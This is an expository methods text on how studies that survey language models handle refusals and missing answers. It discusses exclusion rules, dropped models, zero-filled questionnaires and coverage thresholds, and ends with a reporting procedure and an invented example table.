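*People Are Not Just Their Countries* compared ten models on the same questions by leaving out every question that any model had refused in all 20 attempts. This rule removed the eight mostly controversial questions described earlier. It makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that one model's refusals can narrow the topics the study covers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone accounted for seven of the eight exclusions.

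The study measured alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a model's answers match those of the survey's respondents. It reports the scores before and after the exclusions, which makes their effect visible:

| Model | Questions answered at least once | Score before exclusions | Score on the 45 shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | .695 | .699 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | .746 | .745 |
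| GPT-5.2 | 51 | .609 | .591 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52 | .607 | .581 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 53 | .632 | .608 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning effort | 53 | .614 | .584 |

The exclusions hardly changed the two Claude models' scores, but lowered the others by .018 to .030. A question that a model never answers cannot count towards its score, so Claude Sonnet's score before the exclusions was already based on only 46 questions. DeepSeek and Mistral had answered all the dropped questions, and apparently matched the respondents relatively well on them. Claude Sonnet's lead over GPT-5.5 grew from .088 to .118, although neither model's answers changed.

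The rule also kept any question that each model had answered at least once, even if a model gave 19 refusals and only one rating. The 20-answer example above would count as answered, and its 12 refusals would not affect the score.

To account for this, Wightman and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds, each time drawing 20 outputs from the originals, with refusals included and repeats allowed. If a model had answered a question only once, the draw contained no answer to it 36% of the time, and the question dropped out of that round. Between 41 and 45 questions remained in each round.

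This made the uncertainty much larger. The 95% interval for DeepSeek V4 widened from .608–.609, when only the human respondents varied, to .594–.650. Changes in the model's ratings contributed to this, as well as refusals. The researchers conclude that a model's exact score means little, but the differences between groups of respondents were stable. The eight excluded questions were never put back, so the method can't show what would have happened with them.

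### Dropping models

A researcher can instead keep all the questions and drop the models with missing scores. The analysis in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* needed a score for each of 3,000 combinations of model, question format, outcome and repeat, and only 158 (5.3%) were missing. Hermes accounted for 114 of these (30.4% of its 375 scores), Claude for 39 (10.4%) and Llama for the other five.

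The method could not handle missing scores, so Hung dropped all three models. This removed 1,125 combinations from the analysis, 967 of which had a score. Llama was missing only five scores, or 1.3%. Other statistical methods, such as mixed-effects models, can work with incomplete data and could have kept it. They usually assume that scores are missing at random, which is easier to accept for Llama's five missing scores than for those missing from Hermes.

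The remaining five models answered most readily, so the results may not apply to more reluctant models. Hung points out that the five do not include Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, has promised to ask its models about their preferences before retiring them. As its rules required, the study states that its estimates depend on the exclusions.

The scoring method can also cause missing scores. In the two formats with rising costs, some models never stopped collecting points, so fitting a logistic curve, a common way to estimate the stopping point, gives no result for them. Using it would have lost 30% of the scores and removed two of the five formats. Hung chose a method that kept more of the scores.

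### Replacing a whole questionnaire with zeros

Filling in missing values can keep every model in a study, but the result may then rest on very little data. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* combined the scores of 50 models on 45 questionnaires. One of these, the COPE inventory, has 60 items about coping with stress. With the neutral prompt, 48 of the models gave no usable answer to any of its items. The researchers gave each of these models a score of zero and kept the questionnaire.

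The researchers then standardised the scores, dividing them by their standard deviation so that each questionnaire has the same weight. They had centred the answers on the average of the two models with real scores, so those two scores must have been equal in size and opposite in sign. Because the other 48 scores are zeros, the two real scores end up five standard deviations above and below the average. Two models therefore look extreme and 48 look exactly average, although the researchers know almost nothing about how any of the 50 cope with stress.

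The COPE inventory is only one of 45 questionnaires, so it is unlikely to have changed the study's main result. But it accounts for 2,880 of the 5,113 missing answers with the neutral prompt (56%), which the overall failure rate of 4.5% doesn't show. The researchers required each model to have scores on at least 36 questionnaires, and all 50 models passed because each had at least 44. A similar minimum for each questionnaire would have excluded the COPE inventory.

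### When better coverage gives a worse result

Wang found that excluding items with many missing answers lowered the correlation between simulated and real country averages in Llama's third-person condition. The median correlation was .17 over all 42 items and about zero over the 19 items with more than 80% coverage, and it fell as the coverage threshold became stricter. Wang explains that the excluded items had wide scales, on which the models otherwise did best.

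The correlation may have fallen because the threshold changed the mix of items, even if the remaining answers were no worse than before. In the item list, 23 of the 42 items have a scale from 0 to 10, and these may be the 23 that failed the threshold. The other 19 appear, from their wording and scales, to include all 13 reverse-coded items, which models often read backwards when the scale has no labels. If both are true, the threshold raised the share of reverse-coded items from 31% to 68%.

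Wang could test this with Llama's first-person answers to the same 19 items, since almost none of those answers are missing. A similar median near zero would mean that the choice of items explains most of the drop. Researchers who exclude items with low coverage should check whether the remaining items differ from the excluded ones in topic, scale width or keying.

### Choosing a threshold

Researchers often exclude results when the share of invalid answers exceeds a fixed limit. Ahnert and colleagues set this limit at 10% when they measured how stable the answers were and how well they matched those of groups of people. When they measured accuracy for individuals, they kept every result and counted invalid answers as wrong. Both choices are reasonable, because an invalid answer is a failed prediction for an individual but can't be included in a distribution of opinions.

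They do not explain why they chose 10%. If 10% of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5 are missing, the highest and lowest possible averages differ by 0.4 points. The same limit is much looser on a scale from 0 to 10, where the difference is a full point.

For vote choice, Ahnert and colleagues used total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If 10% of a group's answers are missing, this distance could be wrong by up to 0.10. In the 2025 German survey, restricted choice did better than the first-token method by 0.287, which is too large a difference for 10% missing answers to explain. In the American vote survey, no method differed from the first-token method by more than 0.105, so missing answers could affect the comparison.

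An exclusion limit can also make a method that often fails look better than it is, by removing its worst settings. This may partly explain why the first-token method had the highest agreement across prompt versions among the smallest models (a kappa of .34).

Researchers can choose a better threshold by basing it on the difference the study needs to detect. Suppose two models average 4.0 and 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. If each has 10% missing answers, the first model's lowest possible average is 3.70 and the second's highest is 3.65, so the first still ranks higher. With 15% missing, these figures become 3.55 and 3.73, and the order is no longer certain. A threshold of 10% would suit this comparison but would be too high for a smaller difference.

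Researchers also need to decide what to exclude:

- **An answer** should be excluded from the score if the extraction rule finds no single value, but never because the value is surprising.
- **An item** should be excluded for every model if it cannot apply to a language model, and the researcher should decide this before seeing the answers. If only one model refuses an item, the others can still be compared on it.
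- **A run** should not receive a trait score if it is constant or has too many gaps. With two of ten items missing on a scale from 1 to 5, the possible scores already span 0.8 points.
- **A model** can be left out of a ranking if its gaps make its position uncertain. Its failures should still appear in the report, because they may be the most important finding about it.

### A working procedure

1. **Run a pilot with every model, item and format.** A small sample can miss refusals that cluster on a few topics. A pilot with ten of the 53 European survey questions, chosen at random, would have had about a one in five chance of missing all seven that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused.

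2. **Fix the rules before the main study.** They should cover extraction, retries, exclusions and the main analysis. Hung recorded such rules in the study's repository before collecting the data, including one against recovering answers from truncated outputs in the main analysis. Recovering them as a separate check changed the main result only from .876 to .879.

3. **Save the raw text of every attempt.** The prompt, the model version and the reason the output ended should be saved with it. Wang could test other extraction rules only because all 11.3 million raw outputs were still available.

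4. **Collect one complete repeat at a time.** Hung asked every question once before asking any of them again. If the money had run out, the study would have lost whole repeats instead of having gaps throughout.

5. **Count failures by model, item, prompt and category.** Wang recommends reporting them by item and country, because a single coverage figure does not show where the losses are. The prompt matters as well. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, 7.1% of answers were missing with the neutral prompt, but only 3.1% when the models simulated a typical person.

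6. **Analyse the data in several ways.** At a minimum, the researcher should calculate the score from the usable answers, the lowest and highest possible scores, and the score on the items that all the compared models answered. If these lead to different conclusions, the report should say so.

7. **Report the denominator.** "An average of 4.0 from 8 of 20 answers" tells readers much more than "an average of 4.0". In a simulation, missing human answers can reduce the denominator further. Wang's program could read 77% of the outputs in Llama's third-person condition, but only 76% of the planned comparisons had both a model answer and a human one.

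The table below shows an invented study reported in this way. Three models each answered 20 items ten times on a 1-to-5 scale, and half of the items were reverse-keyed.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers requested | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| No output | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals, deflections and hedges | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Other unusable answers | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Usable answers (coverage) | 194 (97%) | 140 (70%) | 200 (100%) |
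| Items without any usable answer | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Constant runs | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Score from usable answers | 3.60 | 3.90 | not scored |
| Lowest and highest possible score | 3.52 to 3.64 | 3.03 to 4.23 | not scored |
| Score on the 15 items that A and B both answered | 3.40 | 3.90 | not scored |

Model B has a higher score than Model A, and its lead is larger on the items that both answered. But Model B's possible scores extend below and above Model A's, so the order could change if the refused items were included. The researcher can say that Model B scored higher on the 15 shared items, and should list the five items that Model B never answered. Model C answered every item but has no score, because it gave them all the same rating.
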